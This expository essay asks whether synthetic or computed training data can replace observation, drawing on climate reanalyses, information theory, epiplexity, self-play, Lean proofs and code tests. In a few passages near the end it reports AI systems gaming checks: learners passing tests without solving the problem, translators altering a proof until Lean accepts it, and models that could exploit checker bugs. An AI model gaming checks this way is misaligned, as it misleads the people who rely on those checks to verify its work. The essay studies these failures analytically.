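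For Parker, the important difference between observations and reanalyses is how well people know their errors. A manufacturer can compare a thermometer with an accurate reference and tell buyers that its readings are within, say, 0.15 °C. Nobody has an accurate reference for the whole atmosphere, and many reanalyses come without any estimate of their uncertainty. This difference doesn't always hold. Many observations also lack a well-founded error estimate, and a reanalysis of surface temperature in a region full of weather stations is probably quite accurate.

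The historian Edwards (2010) puts the dependence on theory more bluntly in *A Vast Machine*, writing of global climate data that "without models, there are no data." Measurements come from different instruments at different times, and stations move, so researchers have to model the effects of these changes before they can combine the readings. Edwards was answering people who dismiss climate simulations and want to wait for "real data". Different ways of processing the records give different histories of the climate, but these agree closely on the main trend, a warming of about 0.75 °C between 1900 and the time of the book.

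Processing can make data more accurate. In *Towards a Taxonomy of the Model-Ladenness of Data*, Bokulich gives the example of geologists who look for faults by measuring tiny differences in gravity. Gravity also varies with latitude, altitude and nearby hills, often by more than the differences they are looking for, so the raw readings are useless until the geologists calculate and subtract these effects. Bokulich also cites a dispute in which satellite and weather-balloon data conflicted with climate models, and the early data turned out to be mostly wrong. But Bokulich warns that careless processing can also put patterns into the data that were never in the world.

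In *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"*, Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa (2017) agree with Parker on almost everything but want to keep observations and reanalyses in separate categories. They compare a measurement to a fossil and a reanalysis to a computer animation of a dinosaur, which draws on both fossils and simulated physics. They also list phenomena that reanalyses get wrong. Two studies found that reanalyses contained only about half of the observed polar lows, which are small, hurricane-like storms in the far north. Over the Southern Ocean, reanalyses made weak winds too strong and strong winds too weak. A forecasting model trained on such records could reproduce them perfectly and still underestimate storms.

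Nearly every number in a reanalysis is therefore a blend of real and synthetic data, so one can't separate the real parts from the synthetic ones, as one can with a real photograph and a machine-written caption.

### Text as second-hand evidence

Many old weather readings survive only because someone wrote them in a logbook, and Edwards mentions that researchers sometimes find that a logbook was faked. Web text has the same weakness. If a page gives the wrong year that a bridge opened, a crawler that saves the page accurately records what somebody wrote, but the date is only as reliable as the writer's knowledge and honesty. Meng's formula excludes such cases by assuming that the recorded values are true.

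People also choose what to write about. Newspapers report plane crashes far more often than safe landings, so even an archive of accurate articles would be a poor guide to how often planes crash. A thousand pages that copied the bridge's opening date from one encyclopaedia article provide little more evidence for that date than the article alone.

Whether text is first-hand evidence depends on what the model is for. A program that suggests the next word of an email needs to predict what people write, and text shows that directly. For a program that answers questions about bridges, the same kind of text is second-hand evidence. A web page about a bridge is already several steps removed from the bridge, and a synthetic rewrite of the page adds one more.

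### When observation has an advantage

Observation still has an advantage in many cases, because a physical process connects the record to the thing it describes. If a thermometer reads too high, someone can look for the cause, such as sunlight on the casing, and compare the instrument with a reference. They can then correct the old readings, provided they know where the thermometer stood.

Independent instruments make this advantage much stronger. Suppose two thermometers of different designs are each wrong by more than a degree one time in 20, for unrelated reasons. Both will be that wrong at once only one time in 400. Running the same simulator twice won't reveal a false equation, because both runs use it. The CDC's count exposed the errors in the vaccination surveys because it came from a separate source and none of the surveys used it to adjust their results. Some states reported late,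 so Bradley and colleagues allowed for an error of 5% in the count, and the Facebook survey's overestimate was still between 14 and 20 points.

Reanalyses can sometimes be checked in this way. Parker describes a test of one that covers 1871 to 2011 and includes uncertainty estimates. The test compared its temperatures over land with thermometer readings it had not used. The two agreed rather well, but they differed somewhat more than their stated uncertainties allowed, which suggests that those uncertainties were too small for both, especially the reanalysis.

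The advantage disappears when there is nothing independent to compare with. Bradley and colleagues call the CDC figures a "rare external benchmark". The Facebook and Census surveys also asked people whether they were willing to get vaccinated, and in March 2021 their state estimates of willingness differed by 8.5 points on average. No agency counts willingness, so no official figure could show which survey was closer. The advantage is also weak when nobody recorded how the data were produced, or when supposedly separate sources share an origin, as copied web pages and inherited benchmark labels do.

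Synthetic data can be easier to check than real data in at least one respect, because their makers know the right answer. Bokulich describes how researchers use synthetic data to test methods for correcting the fossil record, which is incomplete and biased. They invent a history of life in which they know the number of species at every point, delete part of it to imitate the gaps in real fossil collections, and see whether a correction method recovers the original numbers. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on real fossils, but even one that passes may fail on them, because the real record may have lost species in ways the researchers didn't think to imitate.

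## Can computation alone produce data that teach something new?

Developers often improve models by training them on synthetic data, even though such data seem to contain nothing new. A generator computes its output from its rules, its settings and whatever data it learned from, so it is hard to see how the output could contain anything more. For example, when researchers invent a history of life to test a correction method, everything in that history comes from what they put into it. Information theory makes this objection precise.

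### The data processing inequality

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of an unknown quantity *X*, written *H*(*X*), is the average of log₂(1/*p*) over its possible values, where *p* is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*D*) is the average amount by which data *D* reduce the uncertainty about *X*. The conditional mutual information *I*(*X*;*Z*|*D*) is the average further reduction from *Z* when *D* is already known, and neither quantity can be negative.

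Let *X* be something about the world, such as how slippery a road is. Let *D* be everything anyone has observed about it, and *Z* the learner's parameters after training. Li and colleagues set out the objection for a pipeline that computes everything after *D* from *D* alone. In that case, *Z* has nothing to add for someone who already has *D*, so *I*(*X*;*Z*|*D*) = 0. The chain rule of information splits what *D* and *Z* jointly reveal about *X* in two ways:

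*I*(*X*;*D*,*Z*) = *I*(*X*;*D*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*D*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*D*|*Z*).

Setting *I*(*X*;*Z*|*D*) to zero leaves *I*(*X*;*D*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*D*|*Z*). The last term can't be negative, so

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*D*).

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds whatever happens between *D* and *Z*. Even if a program fits a generator to *D*, produces a trillion synthetic records and trains the learner on them, *Z* can't contain more information about *X* than *D* did. Random numbers don't help, because a random number generator unconnected to the road carries no information about it.

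### Ten real tosses and a million simulated ones

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets 7 heads. The natural estimate of the coin's probability of heads is 0.7, with a standard error (the typical size of the error) of √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 0.145. The true probability could still be quite different, since even a fair coin gives 7 or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time.

The same person programs a simulated coin with a 0.7 probability of heads and tosses it a million times. The share of heads is very close to 0.7, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000,000), or about 0.0005. Anyone who mistook these for real tosses would rule out a fair coin, since 0.5 is more than 400 standard errors away. But the 0.0005 only describes how precisely the simulated tosses estimate the 0.7 that the person typed in. The standard error for the real coin is still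 about 0.145.

Or suppose the coin came from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half land heads 70% of the time. The ten real tosses raise the probability that this coin is biased from 50% to about 69%, and the million simulated tosses do not change it further.

Computation can also lose information. If the person simulates only ten tosses and keeps only the new estimate, the simulated tosses add their own chance error to that of the real ones. For a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.7, the typical error grows from 0.145 to about 0.20, and repeating this process would be a simple case of model collapse.

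### Signals from outside the loop

Li and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that successful pipelines use something besides *D*. This can be a proof checker, a set of tests for computer code, or a fixed list of requirements. They call it an external signal, *S*, and it selects or grades the generated examples. The learner's parameters then depend on *D* and *S* together. The same proof, with the pair (*D*,*S*) in place of *D*, gives

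*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*D*) + *I*(*X*;*S*|*D*).

The added term is the information about *X* that the signal provides beyond what *D* already provided. Suppose a casino inspector has tossed the same coin 10,000 times. A program that knows only about the ten tosses proposes a thousand possible probabilities of heads between 0.3 and 0.95, and the inspector accepts those within 0.01 of the share of heads in the 10,000 tosses. Together, the accepted numbers are much more accurate than the original estimate. Although the program generated every one of them, all of the improvement comes from the inspector's tosses.

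A training loop is information-open if *I*(*X*;*S*|*D*) is greater than zero, and information-closed if nothing enters it except the learner's own output and random numbers. If *Z*ₜ stands for the learner's parameters in round *t*, the limit for the next round is

*I*(*X*;*Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*;*S*|*Z*ₜ).

In a closed loop the last term is zero, so the learner's information about *X* cannot increase. Human involvement does not determine whether a loop is closed. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) point out in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a system could read instruments and run experiments with little human help and still remain open to correction. They consider a loop closed to the extent that the training targets, the evidence and the judges all come from the same family of models.

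An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most one bit, and less if one of the verdicts is much more likely than the other. For the learner that answers "What is 17 × 23?" correctly in 30 attempts out of 100, each verdict carries about 0.88 bits about its answer. If it were right only once in a thousand attempts, the figure would be about 0.01 bits. Li and colleagues use this to argue for tests that accept every good answer. If a question has 1,000 equally good answers and the test accepts only one of them, even a learner that always answers well will usually fail, and the verdicts will say almost nothing. (The comparison seems a little unfair to reference answers, because developers normally show them to the learner instead of waiting for it to hit on them by chance.)

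Li and colleagues also describe a closed loop of their own that went wrong. They trained a language model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, such as being concise or using the right format. In one version, the model had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and they trained it on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers in every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers hadn't changed and its individual criticisms looked plausible.

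They give no figures for this experiment, which was part of ongoing work, and they present the outcome as exactly what the inequality predicts. That claim seems too strong, because the inequality implies only that the judge couldn't learn more about users' requirements this way. Its verdicts could equally well have stayed the same or drifted towards accepting everything.

What counts as an external signal is also less clear than it looks. Li and colleagues include "frozen" judges, which are models that don't change while the learner trains. If such a judge learned only from *D*, then *I*(*X*;*S*|*D*) is zero. The judge can still be useful, because it may have kept information that the learner lost or never picked up, which makes *I*(*X*;*S*|*Z*ₜ) positive. But it can't raise the learner above the original limit, *I*(*X*;*D*).

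Arithmetic is an even harder case for the formula. The product of 17 and 23 is certain to be 391, so its entropy is zero, and a program that checks multiplications can't reduce it. Taken literally, the formula implies that such a checker has no value. But Li and colleagues count mathematics among the fields where synthetic data have worked best, because programs can check the answers, so Shannon's measure must be leaving something out.

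### Learners with limited computation

According to Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Shannon's information theory ignores how much computation an observer needs. It assumes the observer can work out every consequence of what they know, however long it takes. Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, makes the same assumption. The first billion digits of π have a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them, regardless of how long it runs. By either measure, a network that has taught itself superhuman chess through self-play contains hardly more information than the rules of chess and a short training program.

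Pseudorandom number generators show how much the observer matters. These are deterministic programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string of bits. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output, the output's entropy is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines every bit. But if the generator is secure enough for cryptography, no practical program without the seed can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. To such a program, the output looks like a million random bits. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this for observers that run in polynomial time, assuming that secure generators exist. Most cryptographers believe they do, but nobody has proved it.

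So deterministic computation can create unpredictability for a limited observer. That alone is no use to a learner, since there is nothing to learn from noise. Finzi and colleagues therefore separate noise from structure. They consider all programs *P* that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit *T*. Each program offers a way of describing the data *D* in two parts. One part is the program itself, which takes |*P*| bits. The other is whatever the program fails to predict, which takes log₂(1/*P*(*D*)) bits. Let *P*\* be the program with the smallest average total,

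|*P*| + E[log₂(1/*P*(*D*))],

where E stands for the average over the datasets that the source might produce. Then

- epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") is |*P*\*|, the length of the best program;
- time-bounded entropy is E[log₂(1/*P*\*(*D*))], the part that still looks random to an observer with that time limit.

A million tosses of a fair coin have a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting them is a tiny one that assigns 50% to every toss. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. English text has a lot of both, because a program that predicts it well has to contain a good deal of spelling, grammar and general knowledge, and will still often be wrong about the next word.

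### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information each one absorbs in training. The loss, computed with base-2 logarithms, is the number of bits needed to encode the next token using the network's predictions. For every training token, they take the loss when the network first processed it and subtract the fully trained network's loss on the same token. The sum of these differences is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

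In a hypothetical example, three learners each read a million tokens, starting at a loss of 10 bits per token. The first trains on noise and stays at 10, so the area between its loss curve and its final loss is zero. The second trains on a simple repeating pattern. Its loss falls in a straight line to 2 over the first 1,000 tokens and stays there, so the area is ½ × 1,000 × 8, or 4,000 bits. The third trains on richer material, and its loss falls in a straight line to 2 over the whole million tokens, so the area is 4 million bits. It ends at the same loss as the second learner but had to absorb a thousand times as much.

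The estimate relies on the fact that anyone can replay the training from the bits recorded during it, and so reconstruct both the data and the trained learner. Subtracting the bits needed to encode the data for someone who already has the trained learner should leave the information in the learner.

Finzi and colleagues admit that their estimate from the loss curve isn't rigorous. Both quantities are upper bounds, so their difference isn't a bound, and the resulting program might exceed the time limit. They also used a stricter method, which trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples to the student. This usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The estimates from the loss curve were typically several times larger, but both methods ranked datasets in much the same way. Comparisons between datasets are therefore more trustworthy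 than the absolute numbers.

### Experiments with cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation alone can produce structure. Each automaton is a row of cells, each in state 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new state depends only on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

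The learners were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with one to nine layers. Given a row of 64 cells, they had to predict the row 48 steps later. The researchers estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of these final rows under each of three rules.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly to the best possible level | Low | Low |
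| 30 | Didn't improve | As high as possible | None |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so after 48 steps the whole pattern has moved 48 places to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the learners found no pattern they could use to predict the result. Under rule 54, a cell changes its state whenever at least one of its neighbours is 1. This produces small patterns that travel along the row and interact when they collide, and a learner that recognises them can predict part of the outcome.

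Eight bits are enough to specify any of these rules, and all three automata ran for the same number of steps. The starting row and the rule determine the final row, so an observer with unlimited computation would learn nothing from any of the three datasets beyond the rule. The differences in the table come from what each computation does and what a learner with limited computation can learn from it.

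A follow-up experiment with rule 54 supports this explanation. Some learners had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out intermediate rows, 16 rows in all. With little computation, the learners that predicted directly did better, and their epiplexity at first rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, writing out the rows suddenly became the better method, and the estimated epiplexity dropped. The learners that wrote out rows had probably discovered the short rule and were applying it repeatedly, so they no longer needed a catalogue of travelling patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where learners can seldom find a short rule.

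Noguer i Alonso (2026) remarks in *Financial Epiplexity* that a learner that sees only the prices from a simulated financial crisis has to discover how the crisis spreads. If the learner also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse. The result for rule 54 suggests that this happens only if the learner has enough compute to run the code.

A learner can acquire a procedure that its generator never used. Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 for only four steps to rows of 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row from the learner. Each hidden cell doubles the number of possible starting rows, so hiding five leaves 32 candidates. The learners reached the lowest loss that the missing cells allowed, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if they tried every candidate and eliminated those that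 didn't fit. The generator only applied the rule and deleted a few cells. The estimated epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells.

### Does the structure help with new tasks?

A learner could absorb much of an automaton's structure without getting better at anything else. Finzi and colleagues tested transfer with chess games from the website Lichess, written in two formats. In one, the moves came first and the final position last, so the learner only had to keep track of the pieces to predict the position. In the other, the position came first, and the learner had to work out how the players might have reached it. Both versions contain the same games, and a trivial program converts one into the other, but the version with the position first had higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy.

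The researchers then trained learners with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The two versions led to the same accuracy on difficult chess puzzles. When the learners judged which side was ahead and by how much, on a nine-grade scale, those trained with the position first were significantly more accurate. This evidence is modest because the researchers compared only two formats and found an advantage on only one task.

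In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and transfer "largely untested" before their work. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter learner on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code, for 15 billion tokens each. Epiplexity correlated strongly with the average score on seven tests (*r* = 0.88), but with only five data points the result is at the edge of statistical significance.

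They also used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.2% for an unselected mixture and 42.8% for the best competing method. For smaller models, the advantage over the competing method was only 0.1 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded a generator for producing text that raised the learner's epiplexity, without using an outside verifier. The learner did better on GLUE, a set of language tests, than one trained on text from the unrewarded generator. The inequality allows this improvement because the learner had already trained on other text and could have made better use of what that text contained. Gu, Payani and Ellis found in *PRECOCIAL* (2026) that streams of abstract symbols from a program speed up later training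 on English text, and something similar may be happening there.

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". A learner may absorb a lot from high-epiplexity data, none of which matters for the task at hand. Epiplexity also doesn't measure whether the data are correct. The braking simulator that doubles every distance by omitting the 2 from its formula produces records with about as much structure as the correct one, and a learner would pick up the wrong formula just as easily.

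### Known facts and open facts

The inequality and the experiments on epiplexity are compatible because the inequality limits how much a learner can know about *X*, given the observations, while epiplexity concerns how much structure the learner can extract with the computation it has. Zenil and colleagues describe the conservation of information as a ceiling. They add that with finite resources, the choice of representation and search method affects how much of the available information a system can extract. A learner far below the ceiling can improve a great deal through computation alone.

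The million simulated coin tosses can be useful in this way. If someone divides them into 100,000 groups of ten, the share of heads will vary between groups with a standard deviation of about 0.145, which is the standard error of the original estimate. A person who has never seen the formula can therefore discover by simulation how unreliable ten tosses are. The answer was implicit in what they already knew, but they had no way of using it. They still can't find out from the simulated tosses whether the real coin is fair.

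The same goes for the braking simulator. A learner can use it to see how speed and friction together determine the stopping distance, but the driver in Lapland can't use it to find out whether the friction coefficient on the road ahead is 0.1 or 0.2 this morning. Someone or something has to measure the friction. At 20 m/s, the stopping distance is 204 m if the coefficient is 0.1 and 102 m if it is 0.2.

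An unobserved fact is open in this sense if the observations and the accepted theory together allow more than one answer. The dates of solar eclipses fifty years from now are not open. Astronomers can calculate them because past observations and the laws of motion leave practically no other possibility. If the theory were wrong, more computation would make the calculated dates more precise but would not correct them.

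This also explains why a multiplication checker is useful. The rules of arithmetic determine every answer it gives, so an observer who could work out all the consequences of those rules would learn nothing from it. A learner that gets 17 × 23 right only 30% of the time cannot do this, so the checker's verdicts give it new information.

Philosophers have faced the same puzzle about deduction. The conclusion of a valid argument must be true if the premises are, so it rules out no possibility that the premises left open. If information consists in ruling out possibilities, a proof provides no information, and mathematicians learn nothing beyond their axioms. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". The puzzle closely resembles the data processing inequality, with the premises as *D* and the conclusion as *Z*.

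Limits on computation at least partly explain how computed data can teach something new. The number 391 has only one pair of prime factors, 17 and 23, and finding them takes a moment. The product of two 300-digit primes also has only one pair, but no published method can find it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Announcing those factors rules out no logical possibility, since the product already determines them, but it tells other people something they couldn't have worked out.

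Finzi and colleagues prove a related result about functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, again assuming that such functions exist. For a limited observer, an input followed by its output has less time-bounded entropy than the output followed by the input, although the Shannon entropy is the same in both orders. They count deriving new mathematics from axioms among the cases their theory should explain. But they define epiplexity for sources of data and the programs that best predict them, so it doesn't measure how much a mathematician learns from a single theorem.

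## Which data can be checked without observing the world?

A simulator's records of a braking manoeuvre can be wrong about real cars, because the simulator only models them. But when a program plays chess against itself, the games are real chess games, because the program applies the rules that define chess. The source model is then the subject itself, so whatever is true in the model is true of chess. The same holds for mathematics and, within limits, for computer code.

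### Board games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a network with random parameters. For any position, the network outputs a probability *p* for each move and a number *v* between −1 and 1, which predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. AlphaZero then played 44 million games of chess against itself, in a cycle of four steps:

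1. Search: before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play could continue. It favours moves that it has seldom tried in this search, that the network considers probable, or that have led to positions with high predicted values. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π.
2. Game: the program chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends.
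3. Label: the rules determine the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game gets this result as its label, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. Update: the training program changes the parameters to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*, plus a small penalty for large parameters. The sum runs over all moves. The next games use the new parameters.

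If the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the player loses, it is 1.44. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, which are usually better because the search looks ahead. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. After the full nine hours it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

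The label *z* is certainly right about how the game ended, but it is a less reliable measure of how good a position was. If a player blunders in a winning position and loses, the training data still label that position −1. Blunders should become rarer as the program improves, so the labels should improve too. The rules of chess didn't determine every label, because Silver and colleagues stopped very long games and counted them as draws. The move probabilities π aren't guaranteed to be right either, since they depend on the network's own evaluations.

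The network's skill is also specific to one game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Even within a game, self-play can leave gaps, because the network may never encounter certain kinds of position.

### Mathematics

Mathematical proofs, like chess games, can be checked against rules without observing the world. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its proof checker, a comparatively small program called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to find such proofs much as AlphaZero learned chess.

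AlphaProof started with human data. The researchers trained its network on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written mathematics in Lean. AlphaProof also needed many different statements to practise proving, whereas a chess program can start every game from the same position. Few such statements were available in Lean.

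The team therefore trained a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. The team then trained the model further on problems that already had a trusted translation, keeping the attempts that AlphaProof could prove equivalent to that translation. The model eventually turned about a million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

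The main training cycle worked as follows:

1. A scheduling program picks a statement and randomly asks for either a proof or a disproof.
2. The network receives the current state of the proof and suggests several next steps. Lean carries out the valid ones, and the search continues from the most promising results.
3. If the search finds a complete proof or disproof that Lean accepts, its steps become training data. The program discards failed attempts.
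4. The network learns to predict the successful steps and how many steps remain.

Hubert and colleagues initially allowed 250 simulations per attempt and gradually raised the limit to as many as 16,000 for statements that AlphaProof kept failing to settle.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof trained on variants of each problem for two to three days before it found a proof. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that a mathematician published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

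### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what its author intended. The mathematics blog Xena gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is 3 or more. A Lean version that allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The false version looks right at first glance, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

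Automatic translation of math problems into Lean is often wrong. Lean experts judged one AlphaProof translation for each of 50 Olympiad problems and 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Only 60% of the Olympiad translations and 64% of the Putnam translations were correct, even though the system had already filtered out candidates that failed automatic checks.

These errors did less harm to AlphaProof's training than one might expect. As Hubert and colleagues point out, a mistranslated statement is still a valid problem to prove or disprove. A learner that refutes the faulty version of Fermat's theorem has learned something true about natural numbers. But the errors may have affected the mix of problems, since the translator was much worse at some subjects than at others:

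| Subject | Correct translations of Olympiad problems | Olympiad problems solved with the most computation |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

The second column comes from the sample of 50 problems, and the third from a larger collection that experts translated by hand. AlphaProof may have done badly in combinatorics partly because it trained on few faithfully translated combinatorics problems, or combinatorics may be harder both to translate and to prove, and we can't tell which from these figures.

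Mistranslation becomes a serious problem when someone presents the formal proof as an answer to the original question. A person then has to read the formal statement, which can be a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, the statement's definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The author considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, although the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier.

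Even if the statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system asked to translate a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They argue that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. A translator could still be right most of the time. If a model trains on the Lean proofs, Lean has checked its training data directly, but if it trains on the written proofs, the check is only as good as the translation.

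### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

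Xena notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had any Lean code, so Lean never checked the faulty argument, and the withdrawals don't show that proof checking failed. They are also weak evidence for proof checking. All three go back to a single error, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error in a random manuscript would more likely than not have been in one of those anyway.

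For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results. But a training set that marked every paper with code as "checked" would mislabel about one in eight of the main theorems.

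### Code and tests

Running a program shows what it returns for a given input, so training data about program outputs can be correct without human labels. Checking that a program is right for every input is harder, so developers usually test only a limited number of cases, comparing the program's output with the expected output.

Suppose a program has to recognise leap years and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every year divisible by four passes all three tests, but it is wrong about 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. If programs that pass the tests are added to the training data, this faulty program is included as a correct example.

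*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) measures how often this happens in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems repair faults in real software and a repair counts as correct if it passes a selection of tests. The study found that 7.8% of the repairs counted as correct although they failed the developers' full set of tests. Of the repairs that passed, 29.6% made the software behave differently from the human repair. Many of these differences were harmless, but on inspection the researchers judged 28.6% of the differing repairs to be definitely wrong, or about 8% of those that had passed.

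Training can make such gaps worse. Li and colleagues argue that a learner tends to pick up whichever part of a training signal is most efficient to learn. If passing the tests is easier than solving the problem, the learner may get better at passing tests.

Some facts about programs do require observation. A program's speed depends on the chip, so someone has to measure it. Li and colleagues mention systems that generate low-level code for fast computation, check that its results are correct and then select the fastest version.

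### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers are programs, so they can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive integer eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof that Lean accepted. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the disproof because of a different bug.

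De Moura concludes that independent checkers are still worthwhile, since the false proof needed two separate bugs to get through. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is more skeptical, and its author knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had let through. That may be partly because there were few errors to catch. Breitner writes that people had found very few such bugs before 2026.

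The Collatz case also shows a limit of independent checks. Two checkers with unrelated faults rarely make the same mistake by chance, but the Collatz proof was tailored to the weaknesses of both. A model trained with rewards for accepted proofs could in principle find such a proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which Anthropic's Claude models wrote under Breitner's supervision. The models also proved that its method can't accept a contradiction, and mathematicians used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) lists what one still has to trust: the consistency of set theory, which the proof about con-leche assumes; Lean's official kernel, which checked that proof; and the software that turns con-leche into a running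 program, which could contain bugs.

### Do these checks depend on observation after all?

All of these checks run on physical machines, and people have to read the results on a screen. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that computer proofs make mathematics partly empirical. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to work through more than a thousand configurations. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour.

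According to Tymoczko, mathematicians can survey a traditional proof from beginning to end, but nobody had surveyed this one. They accepted the computer's part because experience with computers had led them to consider the machine reliable. Tymoczko compared this with an imaginary community on Mars that trusts a brilliant mathematician called Simon so much that "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in a proof. We may have better evidence that our computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but it is still evidence about how something in the world behaves.

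Proofs have since become even harder to survey. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude produced a Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to Xena. When Xena's author tried to check it, the computer ran out of memory, and the author had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

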